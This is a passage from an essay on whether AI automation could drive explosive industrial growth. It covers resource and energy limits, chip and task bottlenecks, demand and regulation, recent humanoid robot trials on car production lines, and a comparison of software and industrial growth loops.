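Metals are less of a problem. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only slightly. Copper is one of the harder cases. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. Binder estimates that miners in an economy ten times as large would be working ore with about 0.15% copper, and would need more than three times as much equipment per ton of copper. At around 0.1%, copper stops forming separate grains that miners can sort from the rock, and the energy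 needed to extract it might rise a hundredfold or more. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment, though motors would be about 30% larger. A reader suggested that gold and silver are a harder problem, since electronics use both and extracting them from common rock would be prohibitively expensive.

Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to set the final limit on industrial growth on Earth. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet could power 10¹⁴ humanoid robots if each used as much energy as a human body. But that many robots would have about 1.5 square metres of land each. To power them, solar panels that were 20% efficient would have to cover a quarter of the Earth's surface, an area nearly as large as all its land.

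The limit is therefore probably much lower, but it still leaves room for a lot of growth. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when Davidson and Hadshar wrote, so even a thousandth of their limit would allow the number to grow about a millionfold, or 20 doublings.

### Parts that the loop cannot make

A network of factories that makes everything except one essential part can grow only as fast as the outside supply of that part grows. If robots could build every part of new robots except the chips, and the supply of chips doubled every six years, the number of working robots would eventually double every six years too.

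The main objection in the discussion of Binder's first post was about chips. One commenter thought doubling the production of advanced chips every year with current technology might be the main bottleneck, though probably not enough to prevent a fairly fast explosion. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital the economy would need, and that chip makers could offset long delays by starting more plants at once. The commenter responded that it was unclear whether money could expand such a complicated industry so quickly.

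The commenter has a point, because a part's share of total cost is weak evidence of how hard it is to make more of it. Binder conceded that the bottleneck might be hidden inside one of the larger industries in the tables. Another commenter suggested that only the most advanced chips would be scarce, and that robots that could run on older chips would largely avoid the problem.

The economists Jones and Tonetti make a similar argument about tasks. In their model every task is essential, so even infinite output of some tasks leaves total production finite. Binder accepts that a few tasks might be hard to automate, but replies that workers freed from the automated tasks could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow about 20-fold before it needed more workers.

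Both can be right, because a 20-fold rise is a little over four doublings. At Binder's pace, that would transform the world in a few years, and then growth would slow to the speed of the remaining human work. Binder expects engineers to automate the last tasks before that happens, but he has no calculation to support this. The reply also depends on the freed workers learning the missing tasks quickly, which is doubtful if the work is repairing the machines that make advanced chips.

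### Demand and regulation

Automated industry would also need buyers for its output. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply to earlier forecasts of this kind, argues that if the owners of capital spent their whole income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. A commenter on Binder's first post made the same point by asking who would buy a car every other day.

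Others replied that growth doesn't need consumers if the owners of the machines want something else, such as winning an arms race. The commenter found these scenarios too special to count as the normal course of an economy. Binder answers that demand would last for a while anyway, since giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or three to four doublings. After that, growth would depend on new wants or on competition among companies and states.

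Competition is also the main reason Binder thinks regulation would slow an industrial explosion but not stop it. A country that started two years before its rival would have four times its rival's output if both doubled every year. States that banned the robots would therefore fall behind quickly, and Binder expects that "someone would say yes". Vinge had earlier made the same argument about AI. Its weakness in both cases is the assumption that governments could not agree on limits or enforce them, though robot factories, mines and power stations are much harder to hide than software.

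Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, sums up Binder's work as showing that an industrial explosion is possible but doing very little to establish how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables show what an automated economy could produce, while the forecast also depends on whether full automation arrives and what people then allow. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, likewise lists regulation and physical bottlenecks among the open questions.

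### Factory robots in late 2026

More than four million industrial robots now work around the world, but factories still need people. According to *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2026), a modern car plant with 1,000 robots employs between 3,000 and 5,000 workers. The work left for people usually involves soft, fragile or awkwardly shaped things.

General-purpose robots are improving quickly at this kind of work. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July, could control a humanoid's whole body as it walked, crouched and handled objects. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reported that the model could also adapt to a new robot within a few hours.

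Parada (2026) announced its successor in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November. The gains were large but uneven. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

Google DeepMind also tested the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One AI model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training had markedly improved performance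 and that performance fell only slightly on the real line, as 科创板日报's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026) reports.

The trial was a proof of concept, a test of whether something can work at all. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the task took or how fast the line was moving. The number of attempts affects how precisely the robot's success rate can be estimated. If it succeeded 24 times out of 25, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%, whereas 960 successes in 1,000 attempts would narrow the range to about 95% to 97%.

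Even an exact 96% would be too low for a factory without people. A robot that made one attempt a minute would fail about every 25 minutes. Failures also add up along a production line. Fang and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 stations works 99% of the time, only about 60% of cycles finish without a fault. At 99.9% the figure is 95%, and at 96% it would be 13%. Robots that detected and corrected their own mistakes would do much better, but the trial results don't show how often Apollo 2 can do this.

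Success at sorting brackets also does not show that robots could do the rest of the work in a car plant. Mercedes-Benz chooses tasks for its humanoids carefully. Its production chief, Joerg Burzer, told WardsAuto that the right ones are "repetitive and hazardous" (*Mercedes Uses AI and Humanoid Robotics in Production Overhaul*). The industrial loop would also need robots to build new factories, repair one another and run mines, with very little human help. The trial tested none of that, nor whether the robot costs less than a worker.

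### The two loops compared

| | Software loop | Industrial loop |
|---|---|---|
| What each round produces | Better algorithms and models | More machines, factories and power stations |
| Generation time at first | Seconds for surrounding software, months for a new model | About a year, perhaps several |
| Copying the result | Almost immediate on existing chips | Factories have to build every copy |
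| Main brakes | Harder research, limited computing power | Construction, energy, chips and land |

The industrial loop has a longer generation time than the software loop and a higher minimum, so it is less likely to come close to singular growth. But it doesn't need new ideas to keep going. A software loop stops if research gets too hard, whereas robots with unchanging designs could keep building copies of themselves until they ran short of something they needed or people stopped them.

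Each loop could also speed up the other. More factories would mean more chips and electricity, which would ease the computing bottleneck in AI research, and better AI would design better robots. A software loop that had stalled for lack of chips might therefore start again, but only as fast as industry could build more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that progress will speed up least in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, and more laboratories and equipment would help there.

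Neither loop needs ASI to begin. Binder's estimate of one doubling a year assumes only AGI, and ASI would mainly shorten later doubling times. It is less clear whether the industrial loop needs AGI. Bacteria reproduce without any intelligence, and von Neumann's self-reproducing machine only follows the instructions on its tape. Many narrow systems, each good at one job, could in principle run a network of factories.

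The industrial loop probably needs broader abilities than the programming and research skills that might be enough for the software loop. A self-reproducing economy has to mine, build, transport and repair, and deal with whatever goes wrong in thousands of places. People could fill the gaps for a while, as they do in today's car plants, but growth would then depend on how many people were available.
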